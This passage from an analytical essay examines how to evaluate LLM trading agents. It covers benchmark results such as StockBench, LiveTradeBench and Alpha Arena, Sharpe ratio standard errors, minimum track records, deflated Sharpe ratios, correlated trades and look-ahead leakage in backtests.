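Several benchmark studies have compared trading results with scores for knowledge or writing. Yuan and colleagues used GDPVal, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. They found that GDPVal scores had a correlation of 0.62 with scores on their benchmark's retrieval section but only 0.16 with crypto trading results. They infer that professional work and trading draw on fundamentally different abilities.

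Twelve models are too few to support that inference. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.16 runs from about -0.46 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. The model scores printed in the paper give a correlation of 0.04, not 0.16. Leaving out Grok 4.1 Fast, which excelled at the professional tasks and apparently hardly traded, raises it to 0.35.

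StockBench, a backtest by Chen and colleagues, is often cited for a related claim, that success in answering finance questions does not carry over to trading. The paper makes this claim but reports no question-answering scores for the models it tests, so readers cannot measure the relationship. A model's reputation was a poor guide to its returns in the backtest. Over the four months, GPT-5 returned 0.3%, slightly less than the 0.4% from buying and holding all 20 stocks, while the much smaller Qwen3-30B returned 2.1%. According to the abstract, most models struggle to beat buying and holding, but 8 of the 13 models earned a higher return than that baseline, and all 13 had a smaller drawdown.

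These differences may not mean much. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the runs of a single model varied widely. The standard deviation of returns was 1.7 percentage points for Kimi-K2 and 3.9 for GPT-OSS-120B. The best model was only 2.1 points ahead of the baseline. Rankings also changed with the market. GPT-OSS-120B was last from January to April 2025, when prices fell, and first from May to August, when they rose. Every agent did worse than buying and holding in the first period and better in the second.

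Chen and colleagues also used returns to test which information the agents needed. Kimi-K2 earned 1.9% with all the information, 1.4% without news, and 0.6% without news or company figures. This kind of experiment is useful because a text grader can see that a rationale mentions a headline but not whether the headline helped. However, the total drop of 1.3 points is smaller than the usual difference between two runs of the same model.

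The best comparison with a text grade comes from *LiveTradeBench*. It uses scores from LMArena, a site where people read two chatbots' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one without knowing which model wrote which. An LMArena score is thus a text grade from a very large panel of human readers. From August 18 to October 24, 2025, 21 models divided pretend money among 15 US stocks and cash, and separately among ten questions on the prediction market Polymarket. The rank correlation between LMArena score and return was 0.054 for stocks and -0.38 for Polymarket. (The text of the paper relates these figures to cumulative return, while the accompanying chart shows Sharpe ratios. For stocks, the two measures rank the models almost identically.)

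With 21 models, the 95% intervals are roughly -0.4 to 0.5 for stocks and -0.7 to 0.1 for Polymarket. Both include zero, so the evidence that popular chatbots trade worse on Polymarket is weak. The intervals also treat each model as an independent case, although all 21 traded the same assets in the same weeks.

A near-zero correlation between text scores and trading results could mean that writing ability is of no use in trading, or that the results contain too much luck for any ability to show. If the text score is free of noise, the observed correlation equals the true correlation between writing and trading ability multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in results that skill explains. Suppose skill explains 10% of the variation and the true correlation is 0.8. The observed correlation would then be about 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.25, which could easily go undetected in a study of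 21 models. These tests therefore justify distrust of anyone who chooses a trading agent by its chat score, but they don't show that the two abilities are unrelated.

The *LiveTradeBench* results show many signs of luck, or at least of abilities that do not carry over from one market to another. All 21 models made between 1.8% and 6.3% on stocks, though the general movement of the market may explain much of this. On Polymarket, 17 of them lost money. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on stocks but lost 34% on Polymarket, and o3 gained 6% on stocks but lost 55% on Polymarket.

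The agents' rationales mentioned news more often than any other factor. If the agents profited from fresh news, acting late should have lowered their returns. To test whether this stated reason mattered, the researchers recalculated the returns as if each agent had adopted its portfolio several days late. On Polymarket, the delay lowered returns by about 2%. On stocks, a two-day delay made almost no difference, raising returns by 0.03%. The agents' stock returns over those weeks therefore seem to have owed little to reading the news promptly.

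Agents' bets on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine show how hard it can be to tell good reasons from bad in advance. On October 13, most agents switched from betting against a ceasefire to betting on one, after reports that President Zelenskyy saw hope in the Gaza deal and that the United States had shared intelligence with Ukraine. The price barely moved. Four days later, Zelenskyy visited the White House, most agents increased their bets, and the price rose by the next day. The paper treats the first decision as an overreaction and the second as well grounded, but both rested on diplomatic headlines and differed mainly in what the price did next. Even the rise was a provisional result, since it showed that other traders had become more optimistic, not that a ceasefire was coming.

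### Two seasons with real money

The backtest by Chen and colleagues and the live test on stocks and Polymarket both leave out trading fees, so an agent can reshuffle its portfolio every day at no cost. Alpha Arena, a series of contests run by the startup Nof1, used real money, and trades incurred fees. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, in which six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. Every two to three minutes, the program sent each model recent prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, including its Sharpe ratio so far, but no news. The model replied with an order, the leverage, a short justification, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a plan for when to exit.

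Nof1 documents one complete trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On October 19, 2025, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin, citing "BTC breaking above consolidation zone with strong momentum" among other signals. It set one price for taking its profit and another for cutting its loss. Over about the next 16 hours, it reconsidered the position 443 times and kept to the plan. When the price reached the profit target, the exchange sold automatically, for a gain of about $1,840 before fees.

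The text is disciplined but not flawless. Claude wrote that bitcoin was "well above" its recent average when the difference was 0.2%. It also described a recovery from "oversold" conditions, which usually means a reading below 30 on an index of recent gains and losses, but the lowest reading Claude had received was 35.8. The size of the position was a greater problem. The 0.62 bitcoin were worth about $67,000, more than six times the whole account, so a 1% fall in the price would have cost Claude over 6% of its money.

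The account was 23% above its starting value shortly before the sale and 31% below it two weeks later. According to *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网), only Qwen3-Max (up 22%) and DeepSeek v3.1 (up 5%) finished the 17 days with a profit. Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 57% and GPT-5 63%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also reports that four of the six models lost money. An agent that never traded would have come third, so inaction is not necessarily a fault.

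In the next contest, Season 1.5, eight models spent two weeks from November 20, 2025 trading tokens that track American technology stocks. Each model started with $10,000 in each of four versions of the game, for a total of 32 accounts and $320,000. One version was the standard game, another required strict limits on losses, a third showed each model how its rivals were doing, and the last allowed very high leverage. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit and that the models together lost about a third of the money.

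Grok 4.20 had four of the six profitable accounts. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* quotes Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as saying that it made money in all four versions and gained 12% on average. The other seven models had two profitable accounts out of 28. Grok did best in the version that displayed its rivals' performance, where it made 158 trades. With the same prompt, Qwen made 1,418, or about a hundred a day.

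Frequent trading is expensive even if every trade looks reasonable. Suppose each trade is as large as the account and costs 0.05% of its value (an invented but modest rate). Costs would consume about 8% of the account after 158 trades and about half of it after 1,418. In the first season, Qwen3-Max won with only 43 trades in 17 days, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 and lost more than half its money. Trading frequency is evidently not a stable trait of a model family, and Nof1 found that even trivial prompt changes altered the agents' behaviour.

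Azhang told Business Standard that LLMs are good at research and at choosing tools, but they mistime their trades, choose the wrong position sizes, and trade too often. He believes they need elaborate supporting software to have any chance of making money. His company is developing a system that lets private investors build trading agents, so he has a commercial interest in that view, but the contest results fit his description.

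The first season's results don't establish which model trades best, because two weeks is far too short, and Nof1 itself warns against reading them that way. The median model made money in only two of the 11 such contests followed by the blog Flat Circle, according to Business Standard, although every contest had at least one profitable model. The investment blogger magis, in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, considers the results of trading bots so far indistinguishable from random. Qwen came first again in a live currency-trading test described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, but with so many contests and so few entrants, some model is bound to win twice.

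Nof1 has announced a second full season, which had not begun when Sina (新浪网) described the plans. The models will be able to search the web, reason for longer and take several steps before each decision. The plans also include a longer contest and a comparison with buying and holding.

### What it takes to notice each failure

None of these contests published text grades for the rationale behind each trade, so nobody can say how many losing decisions a judge would have approved. We can still ask what kind of evidence is needed to detect each failure.

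| Failure | Example | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrading | Qwen's 1,418 trades in two weeks | The number of trades and their cost |
| Excessive position size | Claude's bitcoin purchase at six times its account | The order, compared with a limit |
| Inaction | The seven steady models in TraderBench | The number of trades over a whole run |
| Wrong arithmetic | Miscalculated Greeks and share quantities | A recalculation |
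| Bad timing | Bets on a ceasefire on October 13 | Later prices |

Bad timing is the only one of these failures that can't be detected until the market result is known. A program can find the others by checking the agent's orders and calculations, sometimes before any money is at risk. A text judge that sees one rationale at a time can't easily detect overtrading or inaction, because both are patterns across several decisions. It could notice an excessive position if its rubric covered position size, but ValueBlindBench's judges agreed least on whether an agent had respected its limits.

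Still, returns drew attention to these failures and show which ones are expensive. An evaluator with only the trade log would see that one agent traded nine times as often as another, but would not know whether the busier agent was wasting money on fees or exploiting opportunities the other had missed.

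## How long a record a Sharpe ratio needs

An agent's bad timing shows only in its returns, and over a few weeks returns are mostly luck. The effect of luck on a Sharpe ratio depends mainly on how long the agent has traded, and a short calculation gives a good estimate of it.

### The standard error

The Sharpe ratio from a test is an estimate of the agent's true ratio, the one it would show over an endless record if conditions never changed. The standard error is the typical distance between the two. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived it for several kinds of returns. In the simplest case, the returns are independent of each other and follow the normal distribution (the bell curve). The standard error is then about

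√((1 + SR²/2) / T)

where T is the number of returns and SR is the ratio per period, such as a day.

Errors in estimating the mean and the standard deviation both contribute to this error. If returns have a standard deviation of σ, the average of T returns typically differs from the true average by σ/√T. Dividing by σ leaves an error of 1/√T, which accounts for the 1 in the formula. The estimate of σ is off by a fraction of about 1/√(2T), which accounts for the SR²/2. This second term hardly matters for daily returns. For example, an annual ratio of 2 is a daily ratio of 0.126, for which SR²/2 is only 0.008.

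Converting a daily Sharpe ratio to an annual one multiplies both the ratio and its error by √252, since a year has about 252 trading days. A record of Y years has 252 × Y daily returns, so the annual error is √252 / √(252 × Y), or 1/√Y. Because the number of trading days per year cancels out, recording returns every hour instead of every day adds almost no precision. An agent's average return depends on its account's starting and ending values, regardless of how often returns are recorded in between.

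| Length of record | Standard error of the annual ratio | 95% interval around a measured ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days of cryptocurrency trading | 4.6 | -8.1 to 10.1 |
| 50 stock-trading days | 2.2 | -3.4 to 5.4 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | -1.0 to 3.0 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| 10 years | 0.3 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

The first two rows match the record lengths of Alpha Arena's first season and *LiveTradeBench*. The one-year interval is 3.92 wide, close to the median of 3.9 that Wang got by resampling actual runs. The four monthly returns of 2, -1, 3 and 0 percent gave a high annual ratio of 1.90, but the standard error of that ratio is 1.86.

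### How many years a test takes

The usual test of whether an agent has any skill divides its measured Sharpe ratio by the ratio's standard error. The result is nearly the same as a t-statistic, and Benhamou (2018) works out the connection in detail in *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond*. By convention, a measured ratio is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

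If an agent's true annual Sharpe ratio is 1, its expected measured ratio after Y years is √Y standard errors above zero, which reaches the 1.96 threshold after 3.8 years. But luck pushes the measured ratio below its true value about as often as above it, so a four-year test has only about a 50% chance of passing that threshold. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires an expected result of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. That would take this agent 7.8 years, and an agent with a true ratio of 0.5 would need 31 years.

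Developers replace language models within a year or two, so a live agent will rarely build up such a record on one model.

Comparing two agents can take even longer, because both estimated ratios contain errors. If the agents hold similar stocks, the same market moves raise or lower both ratios, and these shared errors cancel in the difference. The remaining error is about √(2 × (1 - ρ) / Y), where ρ is the correlation between the two agents' returns. With a correlation of 0.5, it is again 1/√Y. To detect a true difference of 0.5 with 80% power at that correlation, an evaluator needs about (2.80 / 0.5)² = 31 years of returns. With a correlation of 0.9, an evaluator needs about six years.

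### What one good year should change

An evaluator can learn from a record before it reaches statistical significance. Bayesian statistics combines the evidence with a prior estimate, weighting each by its precision. Suppose an evaluator expects the true Sharpe ratios of trading agents, after subtracting the market's return, to be spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. An agent then achieves a ratio of 1.5 over one year.

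The prior has a variance of 0.3² = 0.09, and the one-year record has a variance of 1. The record therefore gets a weight of 0.09 / (0.09 + 1) = 0.083, which moves the estimate from 0 to 0.12. Four years at a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 would move it to 0.40. The record would count as much as the prior only after about 11 years.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed spread. With a spread of 1 instead of 0.3, one year at a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 would raise the estimate to 0.75. A narrow prior is easier to defend, because traders with better data and faster connections already compete for the same mispriced stocks. But an evaluator should state the prior, so that others can see how much of the conclusion comes from the returns.

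*Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists five recurring errors, one of which is to treat a p-value as the probability that the manager has no skill. This ignores the prior. If 100 of 1,000 agents have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the rest have a true ratio of zero, a one-sided 5% test on one year of returns passes about 26 of the skilled agents and 45 of the unskilled ones. Nearly two thirds of the agents that pass have no skill, even though each has a p-value below 5%.

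### Skew, fat tails and the minimum track record

Trading returns often do not follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. They may have negative skew, which means that the large moves are mostly losses, as when a strategy earns a little on most days and occasionally loses a lot. They may also have fat tails, which means that extreme gains and losses are more common than in a normal distribution. Statisticians measure fat tails by kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution.

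Negative skew makes a Sharpe ratio less certain because it links the errors in the average return and the standard deviation. A record that contains unusually few large losses has an average that is too high and a standard deviation that is too low, and both errors raise the ratio. Fat tails make the standard deviation harder to estimate.

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, put these effects into one number, the probabilistic Sharpe ratio. It compares the measured ratio SR with a chosen benchmark SR*, both stated per period:

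PSR = Φ[(SR - SR*) × √(T - 1) / √(1 - γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ - 1)/4 × SR²)]

Here γ₃ is the skewness, γ₄ is the kurtosis, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. For normal returns, the last square root reduces to Lo's √(1 + SR²/2).

*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) applies the formula to a fund with two years of monthly returns. The fund averaged 3.6% a month with a standard deviation of 7.9%, for an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59. If its returns were normal, its probabilistic Sharpe ratio against a benchmark of zero would be 0.982. But the fund's skewness of -2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2 reduce that to 0.913, below the usual threshold of 0.95. A third year of similar returns would raise it to 0.953.

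The probabilistic Sharpe ratio equals one minus a one-sided p-value. It ignores any prior, so despite its name it isn't the probability that the fund is skilled. For a one-year record with a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.5 and normal daily returns, the probabilistic Sharpe ratio against a benchmark of zero is 0.93, while the evaluator with the narrow prior would put the chance that the true ratio is positive at about 67%.

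Solving the same formula for T gives the minimum track record length, the number of returns at which a measured ratio clears the benchmark with the desired confidence:

MinTRL = 1 + (1 - γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ - 1)/4 × SR²) × (z / (SR - SR*))²

The value of z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The fund in the example needs 35 months, whereas one with the same ratio and normal returns would need about 15. López de Prado gives the requirement in years for many combinations, including these:

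| Measured annual ratio and benchmark | Daily returns, normal | Monthly returns, normal | Monthly returns, skewness -0.72, kurtosis 5.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 against 0 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| 1 against 0 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 against 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 against 1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

The minimum track record for a ratio of 1 is 2.7 years, shorter than the 7.8 years of the earlier calculation, because it uses a one-sided test and applies to an agent that has already shown that ratio. Someone planning a test does not know what ratio the agent will show, and has to allow for an unlucky result.

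The required record also gets much longer as the measured ratio gets closer to the benchmark. López de Prado lists an index of equity hedge funds with an annual ratio of 0.68, which needs 6.6 years of data to show a ratio above zero but 93 years to show one above 0.5. The formula can only use the skew visible in the record, so an agent that is prone to rare large losses but has not yet had one will seem to need a shorter record than it does.

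### When multiplying by the square root of time fails

The √12 rule overstates the annual Sharpe ratio when good months tend to follow good months, a pattern called positive serial correlation. Good and bad months then cancel out less than the rule assumes, so yearly returns swing more than the monthly ones suggest. This pattern is common in funds whose holdings rarely trade, because their recorded values lag behind the market.

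Lo derives a multiplier that accounts for these correlations. If each month's return has a correlation of 0.3 with the month before, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional month between returns, the multiplier is about 2.6 instead of 3.46, so the usual rule overstates the ratio by about a third. Among the hedge funds Lo examined, the rule overstated the ratio by as much as 65%, and correcting for this could change the funds' ranking greatly. When returns tend to reverse, the rule understates the ratio.

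Serial correlation also affects the standard error. In the same example, the standard error of the average return is about 36% larger than it would be for independent months. The formula with skewness and kurtosis has no term for this correlation, so it can't be valid in general for serially correlated returns, although López de Prado states in the 2017 slides that it is. López de Prado and colleagues now describe returns that are both non-normal and serially correlated as a long-standing open problem and derive a new approximation for them.

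Another difficulty is that volatility comes in clusters, with calm weeks followed by turbulent ones. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a standard error for this case. But such corrections depend on further quantities, and a contest of a few weeks provides too little data to estimate them well.

Even without serial correlation, the annualization multiplier has to match the number of trading periods in a year. *The Sharpe Ratio* (Gundersen, 2022) multiplies daily ratios by √252 and hourly ones by √(24 × 252). Cryptocurrencies trade 365 days a year, so a benchmark that used √252 for a crypto agent's daily returns would understate its annual ratio by 17%. A comparison between stock agents and crypto agents should state which factor it used.

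### The best of many

Benchmarks and contests draw attention to the winner, and a winner's record is better than its skill even if every calculation is correct. Suppose 13 agents, the number of models in StockBench, have no skill, and their one-year ratios scatter around zero with a standard error of 1. The best of the 13 will have a ratio of about 1.7 on average. For N independent agents, the expected best is approximately

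(1 - γ) × Z(1 - 1/N) + γ × Z(1 - 1/(N × e))

standard errors above zero. Z is the inverse of Φ, γ is Euler's constant (0.577), and e is 2.718. With 100 agents, the expected best rises to about 2.5. Over a shorter test the numbers grow in proportion to the standard error, so the best of 13 unskilled agents over StockBench's 82 trading days would average about 3.

The effect is smaller when agents trade the same stocks, because their results are correlated. If every pair of agents has a correlation of 0.5, the best of 13 is only about 1.2 above the part of the result that all of them share from the market.

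A developer who privately tries 100 prompts for one model on the same year of prices and publishes the best one has held the same kind of contest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) observe in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried, so investors cannot tell how much of a backtest's performance is due to the search.

The standard correction is the deflated Sharpe ratio, from *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014). It is the probabilistic Sharpe ratio with the benchmark SR* raised from zero to the ratio expected from the best of N unskilled trials. That expected ratio is the expression above multiplied by the standard deviation of the trials' ratios. An agent with a ratio of 2.0 over one year scores 0.98 against a benchmark of zero. If it was the best of 13 agents, the benchmark is 1.7 and it scores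 only 0.62.

The correction depends on an honest count of the trials, and it isn't obvious what to count. A hundred prompts that lead to nearly the same trades are much less than a hundred chances to get lucky. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses an estimate of the effective number of independent trials. It also separates the minimum track record from the minimum backtest length, which does allow for the search. The latter is about 2 × ln(N) divided by the square of the best ratio that luck may be expected to produce. To keep the expected best of 100 unskilled trials at or below 1, this rule requires about 9 years of data. (It errs on the safe side, since the more exact expression gives about 6.)

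In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) had AI models read news about large American companies and predict how the stocks would react. They logged every variant they evaluated, chose among the variants on two quarters of 2025, and kept the prices from January to July 2026 sealed until they had fixed the whole analysis. With all 545 trials counted and 139 days of returns, the benchmark for the deflated ratio was 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year. None of the strategies they had registered in advance beat this benchmark after trading costs.

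The sealed period also showed the effect of the search directly. The correlation between the predictions of the researchers' own model and the day's stock moves fell from 0.065 in the last quarter used for selection to 0.020 in the sealed months. In a separate exploratory search, some trading conditions had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 on the data that the researchers used to choose them, but all of these failed on the new data. With a fresh period, nobody needs to count the trials, but it works only once because it becomes part of the search after the first look.

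### Why a negative ratio misleads

The Sharpe ratio is meant to penalize risk, but when an agent loses money it does the reverse. Take two invented agents:

| Agent | Average excess return per year | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | -5% | 10% | -0.5 |
| B | -12% | 40% | -0.3 |

Agent B lost more money and took four times the risk, yet it has the higher ratio, because dividing a loss by a larger standard deviation brings the result closer to zero. A losing agent could improve its score by adding random bets that earn nothing on average, since these increase the standard deviation and leave the average loss unchanged.

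The ranking makes sense at equal risk. If an investor had borrowed to raise A's risk to B's level, A would have lost 20%, more than B. But hardly anyone wants to increase a losing agent's bets. A negative ratio doesn't show which agent did less harm, but it is still valid as a test statistic, because a ratio of -0.5 is stronger evidence of a negative true ratio than one of -0.3 over the same period.

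Negative ratios are common in short tests, even among good agents. An agent with a true ratio of 1 has a 16% chance of a negative measured ratio after one year and a 33% chance after 50 trading days. A leaderboard that includes losing agents should therefore show average return and volatility in separate columns.

### Agents that differ from themselves

The standard error accounts for luck in the market but not for randomness in the agent. A conventional trading program makes the same trades every time it replays the same prices, but an LLM agent may not. Developers can set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero so that it always picks the most likely next word. Even then, *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated runs on identical data produced completely different sequences of trades. The Sharpe ratio of a single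 model ranged from about -1 to 2.

Zhang and colleagues blame two properties of the models. A model has no memory of its earlier trades, so it assesses each situation afresh. It also has to turn smoothly changing prices into a choice between buying, holding and selling, so a slight change in an indicator can reverse its decision. These properties explain why small differences grow, but not why identical inputs produce different outputs. That probably happens because of tiny rounding differences on the servers, which can change the model's output when two words are almost equally likely.

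Their solution is to have the model write a trading strategy as code, which then runs without the model and always makes the same trades. This removes the randomness from execution, though the model may still write a different strategy each time it gets the task. This approach also changes what the test measures, because writing a good rule in advance is a different skill from deciding day by day from the news.

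How much runs differ depends on the agent. In Wang's benchmark, two runs that differed only in their seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. *EvolveTrade* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own trading policies, found far smaller differences. It ran every agent three times in each of several one-month tests. A baseline agent with a fixed policy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.55 in January 2025 (with a standard deviation of 0.14 between runs), 5.88 in September (0.63) and -1.66 in another month of that year (0.25).

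The agent's three monthly ratios have a standard deviation of 3.8, close to the 3.5 that the formula predicts for a single month. Almost all of this variation is between months rather than between runs. The paper presents its repeated runs as evidence that the gains of its self-revising agents did not come from one favourable run. The runs support that claim but cannot rule out a favourable month, because all three traded in the same month.

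### Two fleets and the market day

The largest published record of working LLM traders comes from two fleets that Barton and colleagues ran in 2026. In the token fleet, 3,505 real-money accounts traded 12 memecoins (tokens with no business behind them). In the futures fleet, mostly paper accounts traded perpetual futures. The record covers 90 days of trading over about six months, with a gap of nearly three months in between.

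Both fleets lost money. The median account in the token fleet ended with 49% of its starting value, and 16% of accounts made a profit. Assuming a uniform fee, the futures fleet had lost $217,000 by July 26, and it would have lost $148,000 without fees. The agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for human traders on the same exchange.

Barton and colleagues' first rule for interpreting such data is to treat the market day, not the trade, as the unit of evidence. On March 1, for example, 1,544 of the token fleet's 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. Those purchases are close to a single bet, because they all lose money if the token's price falls.

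A formula from survey statistics gives the size of the effect. If n trades on the same day have results with a correlation of r, they carry as much information as n / (1 + (n - 1) × r) independent trades. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred trades carry as much information as about nine independent ones, and adding more trades that day can't raise that number above ten. In the futures fleet, intervals that treated every position as independent were about 2.5 times too narrow. The analysis covered 6,400 positions over 47 days, or 136 a day, and at that rate a correlation of only 0.04 is enough to produce this error.

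Once the researchers grouped results by day, none of the futures fleet's 8 trading styles, 6 prompt templates or 9 groups of agents was reliably profitable. One group came closest, gaining 0.23% per position, with an interval from just below zero to 0.47%. The researchers had earlier announced that one style and one version were profitable, but withdrew both claims after checking which days each group had traded. By the same standard, their comparison with human traders is weak evidence, since the percentages of profitable trades come from a single four-day window.

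They also ran groups of agents with identical prompts, which ended about $3,500 apart, so a smaller gap between two different prompts is weak evidence that one is better. Shifting an agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21 in one case and a gain of $17 into a loss of $38 in another. They checked one test repeatedly as data came in, and its p-value went from 0.007 to 0.19 and back to 0.03, so someone who chose when to stop could have reported a significant result.

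The agents' habits were much easier to establish than their profitability. The median position used five times leverage in both calm and turbulent markets, although volatility was 5.7 times as high for the most turbulent sixth of positions as for the calmest sixth. Agents saw a short list of the assets that had moved or traded most, and 46.5% of their new positions were in those assets, compared with 8.9% for random choices. These findings describe the agents' choices, so they don't depend on later prices. According to Barton and colleagues, a day of data can reveal such a habit, while judging results takes weeks.

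### Which remedy removes which noise

Running an agent several times over the same days averages out the model's randomness but not the market's. Suppose the daily returns of any two runs have a correlation of 0.8. Over one year, a single run's Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1. Averaging ten runs reduces it to 0.91, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.89. A few runs are worth the cost because they show how much an agent's results vary from run to run. Money for further runs is better spent testing the agent on other periods and markets.

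Comparing two agents on the same days removes the market movements that affect both. The comparison is most precise when the agents differ in only one respect. Barton and colleagues took the futures fleet's actual positions and recalculated each one as if it had closed automatically at a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The automatic exit earned 0.39 percentage points more per position than the agents' own exits, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.57 even after grouping by day. The record was too noisy to show whether any group made money, but it was enough to show that this rule would have reduced the losses.

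Pairing does not add days to the record, however. In another experiment, Barton and colleagues gave three models the same 416 situations from seven days of trading and compared each choice with the best one available in hindsight. All three models fell short by about 2.64 percentage points on average, and their averages differed by at most 0.011 points. When asked again, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. These changes did not measurably worsen the results, because the original choices were no better than chance. An agent that changes its choices less often is easier to test but not necessarily better at trading.

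When two agents' returns are correlated both with each other and over time, a formula may give an unreliable margin of error for the difference between their Sharpe ratios. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026), which tests a portfolio run by several LLM agents, uses a bootstrap instead. The bootstrap draws random stretches of consecutive days from the record, taking both portfolios' returns for the same days, until it has a new record of the original length. It recalculates the difference in Sharpe ratios, repeats the whole process many times, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. Drawing whole stretches preserves the dependence between neighbouring days. The bootstrap can't account for market conditions absent from the original record.

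Scoring each decision separately makes better use of a short record. A portfolio's return can depend on two or three large positions, while individual scores give every choice the same weight and can be compared with others from the same day. Wang's scores subtract the return of SPY, which removes much of the market's movement, and treat all decisions from one day as a single cluster. Across 9,101 decisions, the average five-day result was -0.10%, with an interval from -0.30% to 0.09%. This interval rules out an average advantage of 0.5% per trade, but not one of 0.05%. The average also does not measure the effect of position size, and poor sizing can ruin an account even when the choices are good.

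Forecasts can provide many more separate outcomes than a portfolio, but counting them takes the same care. Yang and colleagues scored forecasts on 72,136 yes-or-no markets, which belonged to only 1,367 events. When one team wins a championship, the markets on whether each other team will win all resolve to "no" at once, so the number of events is a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of markets.

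## Leaked information, market exposure and other sources of a good return

A longer record narrows the margin of error around an agent's return, but it can't correct a return that comes from the wrong source. If a backtest lets an agent read the next day's news, ten years of data will only give a more precise estimate of the value of having that news early.

Wang built the benchmark rta-bench-1 to separate such sources from skill. Its agents trade in the weekly cycle described earlier, and they do so in three very different markets:

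| Period | Trading days | SPY (S&P 500 fund) | The benchmark's 56 stocks in equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026, rising | 217 | +12.1% | +11.4% |
| 2022, falling | 251 | -18.6% | -12.4% |
| 2020, crash and rebound | 253 | +17.2% | +40.1% |

Each period comes in two versions. A named run shows the real companies and dates. A blind run replaces tickers with codes and dates with day numbers, starts every price at 100, and masks companies, well-known people and products in the headlines. In both versions, the agent sees only headlines that appeared before the close at which it decides.

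The study tested six models from four companies on these periods, in 91 runs. They range from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, to mid-size commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study included none of the vendors' largest models, and every model had to decide in a single reply without tools. Wang is the only author, so an independent replication would be useful. The code and price data are public, but the headlines are not, because they come from a licensed feed.

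### News from after the close

US stock exchanges close at 16:00 New York time, and companies often publish their quarterly results shortly afterwards. Suppose a retailer's shares close at $50, good results come out at 16:05, and the shares open at $53 the next morning. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date alone, so the agent can read the 16:05 results and still buy at the 16:00 price of $50, which was no longer available when the results came out.

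Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that needs no language model. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline about results above estimates or a raised outlook, and sells it short (bets on a fall) after the opposite. When Wang matched headlines by date and traded from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade over 444 trades in 2026. When Wang released each headline at its publication minute and traded at the next open, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades.

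Trades on the 178 headlines published after the close account for the difference. They earned 103.0 basis points per trade when timed by the headline's date, but lost 8.3 when timed by its publication time. This implies that the remaining trades lost about 15 basis points each even in the flawed, date-based backtest.

This comparison changes both what the rule knows and the price at which it trades. The price is essential, because an early look at the news is worth little to an agent that trades at a price that already reflects it. In a separate experiment, Wang let LLM agents read the evening's headlines but still filled their orders at the next open. In stocks with such a headline, their decisions earned 0.00% over five days, relative to SPY. Measured from the previous close, the same decisions earned 0.53%, though that return could be luck.

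Later information can also leak into a test in less obvious ways. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, mentions company accounts that were revised after their first release. It also mentions agents that keep notes, because a summary written after a trade must not be available when an earlier decision is simulated.

An error in the benchmark's own code can have the same effect. To detect such errors, Wang replays an agent's recorded replies on a market whose prices and headlines are random after a certain day. If any prompt up to that day changes, information from the future must have reached it. Wang tested this check by planting 48 leaks, including a four-hour time-zone error. The original version started the random data at three fixed points in each period and missed 12 leaks, all in 2026. The agents decide only every fifth day, so the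 check misses a leak that lasts one evening unless the random data starts on a decision day. After Wang moved the starting points to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms.

### A model that remembers the period

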